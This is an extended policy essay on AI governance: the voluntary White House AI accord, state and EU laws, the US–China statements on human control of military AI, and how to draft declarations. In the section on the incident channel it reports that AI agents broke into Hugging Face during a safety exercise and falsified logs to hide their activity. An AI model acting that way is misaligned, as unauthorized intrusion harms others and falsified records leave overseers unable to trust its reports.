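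The accord's signatories also wrote that over time "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). Senator Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, thought the government should first find out which rules companies could accept for themselves, perhaps with some kind of certification. Democratic Senator Brian Schatz saw self-regulation as a reason to act, asking whether companies heading for the biggest share offerings in history would put safety ahead of profit.

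Lawmakers can build on a voluntary scheme only if they can see it. In June Trump asked developers to submit their most advanced models for government review before release, again on a voluntary basis. By September the administration still had not published its framework, and Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked it to do so, partly to let Congress use the framework when writing binding rules.

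The June order did not keep the administration from using compulsion. Lau and colleagues report that in the same month it imposed export controls that forced Anthropic to withdraw public access to two models, then lifted the controls a few weeks later. A government that prefers voluntary measures can evidently still act forcefully, but such improvised controls are a poor substitute for a law that companies can read in advance.

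### After the accord

Five weeks later, Democrats won majorities in both houses of Congress. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites an exit poll in which 56 percent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. The poll is imperfect evidence of voters' views on safety rules, since many were angry about data centres being built near them. Still, the accord clearly had not removed AI from politics.

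Lawmakers also kept drafting binding bills. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that Representative Lieu, a California Democrat, wanted his bill passed before the outgoing Congress ended. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down its most powerful systems, and fine companies up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. On November 19, Trahan published proposed changes to another bill, the FRONTIER Act, which she and Obernolte had developed from their June draft.

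On December 1 it was still unclear what Congress would do, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Divided government could prevent a strong law even if the accord played no part. If senators who had been open to a law said they would now wait to see whether the companies kept their word, that would be some evidence that the accord was an obstacle.

### Laws that went ahead anyway

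The European Union adopted the broadest binding AI law of these years, the AI Act, while its members were signing declarations. The European Commission proposed the Act in 2021, and negotiators reached a political agreement in December 2023, about five weeks after the Bletchley summit. It entered into force in August 2024.

The EU also came close to replacing binding rules with codes of conduct. France, Germany and Italy proposed such codes in November 2023 for developers of the most general AI models, instead of the stricter duties that the European Parliament wanted, but the final law included binding duties for those developers. The three governments had domestic AI companies to protect, which explains their position better than the declaration they had signed at Bletchley.

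South Korea is an even simpler counterexample. It hosted the 2024 summit, and its parliament passed a general AI law seven months later.

The Council of Europe, a human rights organization with 46 member states, adopted a binding convention on AI in May 2024, a few days before the Seoul summit. The EU, Britain and the United States were among the first to sign. However, the negotiators left out national defence and, after pressure from the United States, let each party decide how to apply the convention's principles to private companies. The convention has the legal force that declarations lack, but a country can join it without imposing much on the companies that build the most powerful models. Critics who judge agreements only by whether they are binding would therefore give it too much credit.

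In the United States, the states acted before the federal government. In September 2024 California's governor vetoed a bill that would have made developers test their largest models for catastrophic risks. Its sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, had argued that the bill mostly required what the leading companies had already promised. A year later the governor signed a narrower law, also by Wiener, under which large developers must publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. The companies had promised similar frameworks in Seoul. New York enacted a similar law in December 2025.

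This is good evidence that voluntary commitments can help legislation. Wiener could cite them to answer the complaint that his rules were impractical, and they gave companies time to work out what a framework should contain. They may also have limited his ambitions, since a law modelled on what companies have already accepted is unlikely to require much more. The veto had other causes, including lobbying by companies and the governor's view that the bill focused too narrowly on the most expensive models.

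### Direct opposition and weak laws

Federal opposition is a more obvious reason than any summit declaration for a state legislature to hesitate over an AI bill. In February 2026 the White House wrote to a leader of the Utah Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to a bill on safety plans and incident reports, which it called "unfixable". Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the bill had cleared a House committee without dissent and then died in the Senate. Trump had already signed an order in December 2025 telling federal agencies to sue states over AI laws they considered "onerous", as Roll Call's *White House holds back on national AI framework specifics* (2026) explains.

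Britain is harder to classify. The government that hosted the Bletchley summit had said beforehand that it would not rush to regulate. Labour replaced it in July 2024 after promising binding rules for the companies building the most powerful models, but had introduced no such bill by the end of 2025, reportedly because ministers wanted to stay in line with Washington. Britain's voluntary testing arrangements with companies probably made the delay more comfortable, but it is difficult to show that they caused it.

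Countries that sign AI declarations do not seem less likely to pass binding laws. The EU and South Korea did both, while the Trump administration refused to sign the declaration in Paris and opposed most binding rules at home. Governments that worry about AI are more likely to do both, so this pattern does not show that declarations lead to laws. But the most enthusiastic signatories were not the slowest to legislate, which suggests that declarations do not commonly displace laws.

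A weak federal law could displace stronger rules much more directly than a declaration can. The White House accord left California's law unchanged. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would stop states from placing new duties on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, which covers most of the Utah bill. Trahan's proposed changes would let more protective state laws stand. If Congress passes the original version with lenient federal standards, binding state rules will give way to a weaker federal law.

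## Whether US–China statements on AI give false assurance

The United States and China have the world's strongest AI industries, so a promise between them could achieve more than most summit declarations, but an empty one could also mislead more people. Their leaders have announced three steps since 2024, all non-binding. The two governments' accounts of what they agreed don't fully match.

### What each government announced

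Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima, Peru, on November 16, 2024, two months before Biden left office. The White House announced that they had "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", and the Chinese summary included the same point. Both leaders also called for prudence in developing military AI. A year earlier, the United States had removed a similar passage on human control of nuclear weapons from its own declaration on military AI.

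The second step came during Xi's state visit to Washington in September 2026. By then the Trump administration was calling AI "super intelligence", or SI. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, quotes the White House announcement of a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with another exchange due by November. The two governments also agreed to set up a channel for contacting each other about incidents. The Chinese release, in Xinhua's *China, U.S. reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026), lists the same two measures but calls the technology AI. Trump claimed that Xi liked the new name. Beijing's foreign ministry would say only that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*

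Trump and Xi met again on November 19, 2026, at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen. The next day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions. He presented this as one of the main achievements of the trip, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. But VOA reported that no written statement from the talks included the agreement.

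The Chinese account of the Shenzhen meeting, in People's Daily's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), is more general. Xi said the two countries should guard against AI's security risks and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". The account does not mention military decisions, so it neither confirms nor contradicts Bessent's version. The White House had not published its own account when CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* appeared after the summit, and no written version seems to have followed. On November 28, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that neither side had yet explained how the understanding would work.

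| Meeting | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Lima, November 2024 | Humans control the decision to use nuclear weapons | The same |
| Washington, September 2026 | An SI dialogue and a channel for SI incidents | An AI dialogue and a channel for AI incidents |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Humans are involved in military decisions, and AI does not take "major military actions" autonomously (Bessent, in an interview) | AI stays under human control, with no mention of military decisions |

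The two governments agreed less clearly each time they took up military AI. Both published the narrow Lima statement, but the public has only one American official's description of the much broader Shenzhen understanding.

### What are "major military actions"?

Bessent described the Shenzhen understanding in three ways in the same interview:

1. "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes";
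2. "SI should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions";
3. "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

The three versions would permit different things. Suppose a general approves an operation in which a thousand drones choose and attack their own targets for two days. The first version forbids this, because the drones are making military decisions that no human takes part in. Under the second, it depends on whether "action" means a single strike or all the strikes together. The third allows it, because a human launched the operation.

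Neither government has defined "major". It could refer to the number of weapons, the expected deaths, the kind of target or the rank of the officer in charge. A cyberattack that shut down a city's power might count as major by its effects but not by the number of weapons. Each government can choose the reading that suits its own forces, and both could claim to keep the promise while doing different things.

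The word "involved" is also vague. If software proposes 300 targets in an hour and one officer must approve them all, the officer has 12 seconds for each, and is involved in every decision but probably makes few of them. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that without clear limits on which decisions humans must make, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations. He added that governments still lack concrete scenarios of how AI errors could start or escalate a war, and should work them out before such errors do terrible harm.

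### What changed after each statement

The Lima statement required almost nothing new of the United States. The Pentagon had already said in 2022 that it would keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons, and American officials had been urging China and Russia to make a similar promise. It is harder to judge how much the statement required of China, which publishes much less about its nuclear forces. But no public evidence suggests that Beijing was planning to let a machine launch its missiles, so the statement probably required little new of China as well.

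The statement also left a lot of room for AI in nuclear decisions, since software may still look for incoming missiles, estimate how likely an attack is and suggest responses. Suppose a warning system detects 99 percent of real attacks and raises a false alarm on one day in 10,000, and the chance of a real attack on any given day is one in a million. When the alarm sounds, the chance that the attack is real is only about 1 percent, because false alarms are about a hundred times more common than attacks. A president who hears that the system is "99 percent accurate" might believe the attack is almost certainly real. If he then ordered a launch, the decision would still be under human control, as the two leaders promised.

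Outsiders could not easily tell whether either side was keeping this promise. An inspector can count missiles, but a launch system that waits for a human order may look the same as one that does not, because the difference lies in secret software and procedures. The promise is therefore very weak evidence of what the other side is doing. It is still useful if both governments already wanted to keep it, because each then has a little less reason to fear that the other is automating its launches.

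The test of the September agreement is whether the dialogue and the channel start working. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) described talks held that month as the first AI dialogue between the two countries, but officials had already met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss the risks of AI. Those talks did not become a regular series, so announcing a dialogue evidently does not guarantee one. Xinhua's account of the Shenzhen meeting does not mention the channel or the round of talks due that month.

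The United States was moving toward more autonomy in military AI before Shenzhen. Frudd (2026), in *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*, reports that on September 30 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the use of AI and drones. The Pentagon already had a policy requiring human judgment over the use of force, so an optimist could argue that the new command will comply with both the policy and the understanding. If the understanding requires any real change from the United States, the Pentagon should eventually reflect it in the command's rules or drop a programme. It was too early to expect either by the end of November.

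In June, Senator Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, introduced two bills meant to preserve human judgment and accountability as the US military adopts AI. Neither has passed, and if they did, they would bind the Pentagon but not the Chinese military.

### Did the two governments lower their guard?

So far, friendly statements do not appear to have made Washington careless about China, which is the effect hawks would worry about. Sixteen days after the Lima meeting, the Biden administration restricted China's access to the advanced memory chips that AI systems need and put 140 more entities on a trade blacklist. The next day, Beijing banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, minerals used in electronics and weapons.

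Similarly, on November 16, 2026, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department made it harder for Chinese companies to rent advanced AI chips in data centres abroad. The September agreement had therefore not stopped the United States from tightening its controls. The change came too early to be evidence of how Washington reacted to the Shenzhen understanding.

Bessent does not seem to have been lulled by the AI dialogue with Beijing. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports that he negotiated the dialogue and that his department, the Treasury, wrote the new chip rule with the National Security Council. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he had warned on November 10 that Americans should "harbor no illusions" about their differences with China. After Shenzhen,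 he told CNBC that the United States must stay ahead in AI, and that this had nothing to do with keeping humans in charge of military operations.

Beijing didn't relax either. Its foreign and commerce ministries opposed the chip rule, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), and the commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. In NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*, the Chinese scholar Zhu Feng called the summit the friendliest of the year but said it would not change America's choice to compete with China.

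A hawk could still worry that Washington will become less cautious later. Trump has spoken of selling China older chips, and in NDTV's report the economist Alicia Garcia Herrero says that China needs to stop the spiral of export controls and has an incentive to preserve its relationship with him. If Washington weakened the November rule and officials gave the AI dialogue as the reason, that would be evidence that an agreement had made a government less cautious. But Washington could also weaken the rule because it wanted to sell chips or soybeans.

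Continued rivalry therefore counts against the claim that the statements made each government less wary of the other. It is much weaker evidence of whether either government is careful enough with its own AI systems. A government can watch its rival closely and still trust its own software too much, and racing that rival gives it a reason to.

One would also expect rivalry if the statements were a substitute for restraint. Both leaders can promise human control while their companies build stronger models and their armed forces buy more autonomous weapons, because the promise limits neither. In its report on the same summit, VOA quotes Trump as opposing "any form of globalist regulation". Stan reports that Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had said in September that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance".

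This fits the substitution charge but doesn't prove it, because the charge also requires that a stronger agreement was available. Sarah Kreps, who co-wrote the study of ratification discussed above, said in ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe but value AI for competition, which makes aggressive joint action very difficult. VOA reported that Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought the September results might already be close to the most the relationship could bear. If they are right, the statements did not take the place of a better agreement between the two countries.

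US–China statements on AI could still hinder regulation inside the United States. On November 20 Trump announced that he and Xi would do "some joint guardrails", according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). He gave no details. If he now tells Congress to wait until those guardrails exist, the announcement will have delayed a law. But it could also help supporters of a law, because Trump had long argued that regulation would let China win, and that argument is weaker if China accepts limits too.

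### Did the public relax?

Polls show no sign that the Lima statement made Americans less worried about AI. In August 2024, three months before the statement, Pew Research Center found that 51 percent were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life. In June 2025, seven months after it, 50 percent were, a difference well within the margin of error. However, the question was not about nuclear weapons, and many respondents had probably never heard of the Lima meeting, so the statement could not have reassured them.

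Other polls from 2025 suggest that people want more than the leaders have promised. In a Gallup survey that spring, 80 percent favoured rules for AI safety and data security even if they slowed development. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll in August, 48 percent said the government should never use AI to choose the target of a military strike, while 24 percent would allow it. The Shenzhen understanding does not forbid that use, since a machine could still choose a target for a human to approve.

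ABC News reports that concern about catastrophic risks had been growing by the time of the September 2026 summit, and cites a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in protest at what he considered reckless risks. In the congressional elections of November 3, held between the September agreement and the Shenzhen understanding, more than half of voters in the exit poll mentioned earlier said that AI and data centres weighed heavily in their choice. Local anger about data centres may explain part of this result, but it still suggests that the public did not think the two presidents had the problem under control.

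The demands in Congress also continued after Shenzhen. Representative Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona Democrat, called for Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban artificial superintelligence, adding that it "can't wait until 2027". VOA reports that she was responding to an essay by Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, about the danger of losing control. One representative's post does not show what Congress as a whole thinks, but she evidently did not think the leaders had dealt with the problem.

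Most journalists also made the limits clear. KJZZ reported in its headline that Trump offered "few results", and CNA's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* describes the September summit as short on breakthroughs. Anyone who followed the story could learn what the agreement left out, as with the television coverage of the 1963 test ban. But someone who saw only Udinmwen's headline, that Trump and Xi had "agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI", could reasonably think the matter was settled.

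None of this evidence isolates the effect of the statements. Hacking incidents, job losses, data centres and warnings from AI companies were also affecting public opinion on AI, and any of these could hide a small lulling effect. Researchers could test for one by telling a random half of their participants about the Shenzhen understanding, then asking all of them whether they support binding limits on military AI. Nobody seems to have published such an experiment on any of the three steps.

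The statements could also make people more worried about AI. People who had never imagined a machine starting a military operation might be alarmed to learn that two presidents felt the need to rule it out. Trump sounded more worried than before when he announced the guardrails, saying that the technology "may be too super".

### Would the incident channel work?

The incident channel could change conduct more than the promises about human control because it gives officials something to do. It also has the most obvious gaps. The White House did not say what counts as an incident, and Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that it was unclear what each side would have to tell the other.

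Experts who spoke to VOA had different thresholds in mind. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, thought a likely trigger would be an AI agent gaining unauthorized access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. An agent that broke into a Chinese company's server but damaged nothing would meet Triolo's threshold but probably not Chan's.

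Triolo also pointed out that each government would first need a domestic system requiring companies to report serious incidents. The White House accord with AI companies contains no such requirement. A hotline between governments is also of little use until someone on one side notices an incident, and even a company that wants to report may not know what its system has done. When almost 700 agents built on OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise, they falsified logs to hide their activity.

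Two commentators in War on the Rocks were unimpressed by the September summit. Zack Cooper, of the American Enterprise Institute, called it "pageantry and procrastination". Sam Bresnick, who studies AI and security at Georgetown University, thought the channel unlikely to be useful because China has difficulty sharing information and communicating in a crisis. An episode from February 2023 supports his view. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

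A US–China channel for reporting AI incidents could create false assurance if it goes unused. A year without messages could mean that there were no serious incidents, that nobody noticed them, or that a government didn't report them. The silence would therefore be poor evidence of safety, but officials could easily rely on it if they had spent months setting up the channel and praising it.

The best argument for the channel is that it could stop one government from mistaking the other's accident for an attack. If an American company's agent disabled a Chinese power station by mistake, Beijing would have to decide quickly whether Washington had ordered it. Washington and Moscow set up a hotline for a similar purpose in June 1963, a few weeks before the test ban. In June 1967, after Israeli forces attacked an American ship in the Mediterranean, President Johnson used it to tell Soviet leaders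 that the aircraft he was sending were going to investigate the ship, not to join the war. Nobody knows what Moscow would have concluded without the message, but sending it was plausibly useful and took almost no effort.

A message saying that an incident was an accident only helps if the other side believes it, and a government that had attacked on purpose would say the same thing. Regular talks could help, because a country that already knows how the other tests its models and handles incidents has a better chance of judging whether an explanation makes sense. Bessent said before Shenzhen that he expected the two countries to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release. Bresnick doubts the hotline but sees value in talking, and he thought the best realistic outcome was that the dialogue would help each country understand the other's position on AI safety.

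Some analysts took a similar view of the whole September summit. In CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), they conceded that it produced no major breakthrough but thought its working groups could help keep disputes from escalating. The two militaries also agreed in September to sign a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. If officers use it, the memorandum may do more to reduce misreading than the AI channel.

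Critics can fairly reply that the polls rule out a collapse in public concern but can't show that the statements on human control did no harm. Those statements remove very little danger, so even a small drop in effort could outweigh their benefit. In the simple model used earlier, if effort cuts the danger in half, an agreement that removes 1 percent of the danger does net harm once people reduce their effort by slightly more than 1 percent. A national poll of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about three points, so it could easily miss a change that small.

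The same arithmetic weakens the critics' case, because such a small drop would do little harm. Their case would be stronger if officials began citing the statements as a reason to reject a specific limit on military AI. The leaders could make the Shenzhen understanding more useful by writing it down and defining "major". Their next chance is likely to come in December, when the United States hosts the Group of 20 summit in Miami, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

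## How to write AI declarations that do not become substitutes

Good drafting can make people less likely to mistake a weak declaration for something stronger, though it cannot make the declaration itself strong. Each of the three charges against symbolic agreements suggests its own precautions, most of which have a precedent.

| Charge | Drafting feature | Precedent |
|---|---|---|
| Substitution | A next step with a date | Vienna Convention, 1985 |
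| Substitution | An expiry date | SALT I, 1972 |
| Substitution | A clause saying that the text does not replace law | Vienna Convention, 1985 |
| Political cost | Limits on what a president concedes to opponents | The safeguards of 1963 |
| False assurance | A public list of what the text does not cover | Montreal Protocol, 1987 (in part) |
| False assurance | Reports that show whether conduct changed | Montreal Protocol, 1987 |

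Except for the 1963 safeguards, which were promises Kennedy made at home, the precedents in the last column are binding international agreements. A declaration would have less force, so the same features would probably be less effective in one.

### A next step with a date

By the early 1980s many scientists suspected that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals used in spray cans and refrigerators, were destroying the ozone layer, which blocks harmful ultraviolet light. Governments responded in March 1985 by adopting the Vienna Convention, but it set no limit on CFCs. The *1985 Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer* (Centre for International Law, 1985) requires parties to take "appropriate measures" according to "the means at their disposal and their capabilities". A government could comply without changing anything it did, so the convention was about as shallow as an AI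 summit statement.

The same conference also adopted a short resolution (available on Overheid.nl, a Dutch government website). It asked the head of the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) to convene a working group on a protocol controlling CFCs, and authorized a diplomatic conference to adopt the protocol "if possible in 1987". According to UNEP, its director called the diplomatic conference under a decision its governing council made in May 1985. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, thirty months after Vienna. It committed industrial countries to halving their use of the main CFCs by the end of the 1990s, and in 1990 the parties agreed to phase them out.

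The preamble to the Limited Test Ban Treaty (LTBT) also promised further negotiations, but 33 years passed before the comprehensive ban. The ozone resolution specified what the next agreement should cover, who should draft it, who should call the conference and roughly when. It also let the work proceed without waiting for the convention's parties to meet. Their first meeting was due within a year of the convention's entry into force, and the convention did not enter into force until September 1988, a year after governments had signed the protocol.

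The date was not the only reason the negotiations succeeded. British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in May 1985, two months after Vienna. UNEP records show that the working group had been meeting since January 1982 and had instructions in 1984 to work on a draft protocol. It also helped that a handful of companies made most of the world's CFCs. The resolution organized the negotiations, but a date would have done much less for governments that did not want an agreement.

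The US–China agreement of September 2026 also set a deadline, since it promised another exchange on AI by November. But it didn't require officials to produce a text, so they could meet the deadline just by talking.

### An expiry date

SALT I's freeze on missile launchers was to last five years from October 1972 unless a fuller agreement replaced it sooner. The American delegation tried to give the deadline force by formally stating that the United States could have grounds to leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty if the two sides did not agree on fuller limits within five years.

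The SALT I Interim Agreement expired in October 1977 with no SALT II treaty to replace it. Each government announced that it would keep observing the agreement's limits while talks continued, and the United States stayed in the ABM Treaty. Carter and Brezhnev signed SALT II about twenty months after the expiry. The expiry date had given both sides a reason to keep negotiating, but they could get around it with a statement when it became inconvenient.

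An expiry date can also end a useful agreement. New START expired in February 2026 with no successor, ending the last treaty limits on American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons. An expiry date is therefore better suited to a declaration that requires little, because not much restraint is lost if it lapses. To prevent a quiet extension, the text could say that the declaration ends unless both leaders publicly renew it and report what it has achieved.

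### When a deadline passes

In 2009 rich countries promised to provide and raise $100 billion a year in climate finance for developing countries by 2020. The OECD, which tracked the money, counted about $83 billion in 2020 and found that the target was first met in 2022. No country faced a penalty for the delay. The promise set a collective total without saying how much each country owed, so every donor could blame the others.

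However, the promise included a number and someone was responsible for tracking it, so there was little doubt that the donors had missed it, and developing countries raised the shortfall in later negotiations. If a declaration only set a deadline for "progress" on AI, critics could not clearly show that it had been missed. It also helps to give each party its own task. When several AI companies missed the deadline they had accepted in Seoul for publishing safety frameworks, outsiders could name them.

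### Leaving room for law

The Vienna Convention says that it shall "in no way affect the right of Parties to adopt" further domestic measures compatible with it. This mattered in the United States, where environmentalists had sued the Environmental Protection Agency and the agency had settled by promising to decide by late 1987 whether to regulate CFCs further. American manufacturers did not want to face a national law that their foreign competitors escaped, and in 1986 their trade association supported international limits. The threat of a domestic law therefore helped to produce the Montreal Protocol. A convention that required governments to wait for international rules would have weakened that threat.

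An AI declaration could easily include a sentence saying that it does not replace, delay or satisfy any existing or proposed law. The United States already has at least one relevant law. According to AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might*, Section 1638 of the defence authorization act for 2025 calls for keeping a human in the loop for nuclear decisions. The benefit of the added sentence would be modest. A politician could still cite the declaration as a reason to wait, but supporters of a law could respond by quoting that sentence.

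### Limiting the price at home

Drafting can do least to limit the political concessions a president makes to generals and senators, because he makes them outside the text. He can still choose which concessions to make. Kennedy's safeguards in 1963 included two promises with no end date. Better detection of foreign tests would have helped a comprehensive ban, while intensive underground testing worked against one.

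A reasonable rule is to offer a declaration's opponents concessions that would also help the next agreement. A president who needs the Pentagon's support for a statement on military AI could offer money for testing AI systems, recording what they do and defending networks against attack. He should avoid guaranteeing a particular autonomous weapon, since a later agreement might need to limit it. He could also publish his promises and have them expire when the declaration does.

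A joint statement does not need a Senate vote, which removes the usual chance to demand concessions. But Gallagher, in *Re-thinking the Unthinkable*, doubts that governments achieve much by sticking to "lowest-common-denominator voluntary accords" to keep politics out of arms control. People who think any restraint is dangerous will still oppose the next step, and they will have committed to nothing in the meantime.

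### Saying what the text leaves out

The Montreal Protocol named the chemicals it controlled, at first five CFCs and three related compounds called halons. Companies replaced many of them with hydrofluorocarbons, which do not deplete the ozone layer but do warm the climate. The list did not prevent this substitution, but it made the gap easy to see, and in 2016 the parties agreed to add hydrofluorocarbons.

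A declaration on AI needs a list of what it does not cover, because readers are more likely to overestimate its scope than to underestimate it. The list for the Shenzhen understanding might include targets that software picks and a person approves, AI in missile warning systems, cyberattacks that neither side considers "major", and sales of autonomous weapons to other countries.

The list belongs in the announcement itself, where people who follow the news casually might see it. The carbon tax experiments suggest that such frankness would prevent some but not all substitution.

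### Reporting what changed

Parties to the Vienna Convention had to report the measures they adopted, but the convention left the form and timing of the reports to later meetings. The stricter Montreal Protocol required figures for production, imports and exports, beginning with 1986, the year before it was signed. With that baseline, anyone could calculate how much a country's figures had changed.

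AI declarations need a baseline too. If a government's first report lists twenty policies it already had, readers can't tell how much the declaration changed. Governments should therefore use the first report to describe the rules in force on the day of the announcement, and later reports to explain what has changed and why.

Non-binding reports are easy to skip. In 1986, members of the Biological Weapons Convention agreed to exchange information every year on their laboratories and on disease outbreaks. For about three decades, fewer than half did so in a typical year. Governments are somewhat more likely to report when there are only two of them, because a missing report is more obvious when each expects only one.

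### What researchers are proposing

Most of the recent proposals for the United States and China concern incidents, definitions or verification. *The Straits Times* article "US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks" reported in September 2026 that neither government had publicly endorsed the proposals from a long-running dialogue between the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University.

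On incidents, The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the investor Stephen Wu, who wanted to know who would sit at each end of the planned channel and whether an "incident" would include a stolen model, an intrusion or a market crash. Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon policy chief, has an answer to part of this. Replying to Sisson, in *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, he proposes that the two countries:

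- agree on a list of the ways military AI can fail and the incidents that could result, sorted by risk, expected frequency and how soon they might occur;
- follow a standard procedure for contacting each other when an AI-enabled system does something unintended;
- notify each other of peacetime exercises with drone swarms and share safety lessons afterward.

Melanie Sisson herself, a Brookings scholar, told VOA that an incident affecting nuclear command systems should quickly reach both leaders.

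*Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks* (Al-Sayed, 2026) examines the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers as a model for a channel on AI. Washington and Moscow created the centres in 1987 to exchange secure messages about arms control at any hour. Al-Sayed thinks short messages in a fixed format would force officials to settle practical details they might otherwise avoid. But the nuclear centres passed on information that governments already had about their own weapons, while AI companies hold most of the information about their models. She therefore considers such a channel pointless unless governments also regulate the companies. This objection is strong, so a clause on notification should include a date by which each country will require its companies to report.

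The US and Chinese militaries already have a body that could discuss incidents. UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication* reports that a defence working group on crisis communication met in Washington on November 2–3, though the American side gave no details of any specific agreement.

Even friendly experts have struggled to agree on definitions. Modern Diplomacy's *Preventing Blind Trust* (2025) found that American and Chinese participants in unofficial talks had not finished a shared glossary. The Chinese participants were developing an idea of "meaningful human control", a term the Americans did not use. Jiang Tianjiao of Fudan University wants a shared definition so that the two governments cannot use the same words to justify different amounts of machine autonomy. Sun Chenghao, another Chinese participant, says a government should have to demonstrate human control,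 because the person "in the loop" often does little more than give formal approval.

Verification is the hardest of the three. Kahl points out that the same AI software may run on civilian and military networks, and that a drone with AI can look just like one without it. Inspections intrusive enough to reveal the difference could expose military secrets. He suggests that each side share documents about how it tests its systems, but not the code. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* proposes technical talks on automatic "firebreaks" that would stop AI systems from taking steps toward nuclear escalation. These ideas could build some confidence, but neither would let an outsider confirm that a commander had made a particular decision. A declaration on human control should say that neither side can verify it.

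### Rewriting the Shenzhen sentence

The Straits Times quotes the loosest of Bessent's three versions as "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The following version is only an illustration that neither government has proposed.

| Step | Illustrative wording | What it would cost the parties |
|---|---|---|
| Define the decision | "Neither party will use an AI-enabled weapon against the other's forces or territory unless a person has approved the specific target." | Both give up drone swarms that choose their own targets in a war with each other. Approval takes time and needs a communications link that the enemy can jam. |
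| Name the responsible official | "That person must be the commander responsible for the weapon, must see the evidence for the target and must be free to refuse." | Particular officers can be blamed for mistakes. Each side reveals something about its chain of command. |
| Set a report | "Within 90 days, and then every year, each party will publish its rules for carrying out this commitment and say what it has changed." | Both disclose rules they might prefer to keep secret. China probably gives up more, because it publishes less now. |
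| Set a review date | "Officials will meet by November 30, 2027 to consider wider limits. This commitment ends a year later unless both leaders publicly renew it." | Leaders have to defend, renew or abandon the promise in public, perhaps at a bad moment. |

Only the first step limits what weapons may do. If a commander wants to send a thousand drones against a thousand targets, and an officer needs two minutes to examine each target, a single officer would take more than 33 hours. Twenty officers could finish in 100 minutes, but the responsible commander would have to share authority with nineteen others, which the second step does not allow as written. American officers have talked about using large numbers of drones to slow a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, so the Pentagon might find this limit unacceptable.

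The wording would also need exemptions. A ship's defences, for example, may have only seconds to shoot down an incoming missile, too little time for a person to approve each target. The text would also need to define cyberattacks separately or list them as not covered.

A less demanding version could start with another of Kahl's ideas, which is to require a person to authorize any use of weapons in peacetime encounters, such as when one country's fighter jets intercept the other's aircraft. Neither side needs a swarm in these encounters. The promise would be much narrower, but it would cover situations in which an unauthorized shot could start a crisis.

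The other three steps are no substitute for the first. If the two governments kept Bessent's wording and added a report and a review, each could change nothing and still report every year that humans had been "involved".

### If asking for more produces no text

Washington and Beijing might refuse a text like this, since both have turned down weaker ones, according to Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects no arms control treaty for AI in the foreseeable future. Gallagher describes a precedent from the early Cold War, when the United States insisted on proven inspections before any controls and the superpowers' incompatible demands led to deadlock. Progress came after American strategists argued for limited agreements that each side could check well enough with its own satellites and instruments.

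Whether to hold out for a stronger text depends on how much stronger it would be. Suppose a vague statement would remove one unit of danger and has an 80 percent chance of acceptance, while a precise one would remove five units and has a 40 percent chance. Holding out removes two units on average, versus 0.8 for the vague statement. If the precise text would remove only 1.5 units, holding out removes 0.6 on average, so the vague statement is the better choice. These numbers are invented and leave out any harm the vague statement might do.

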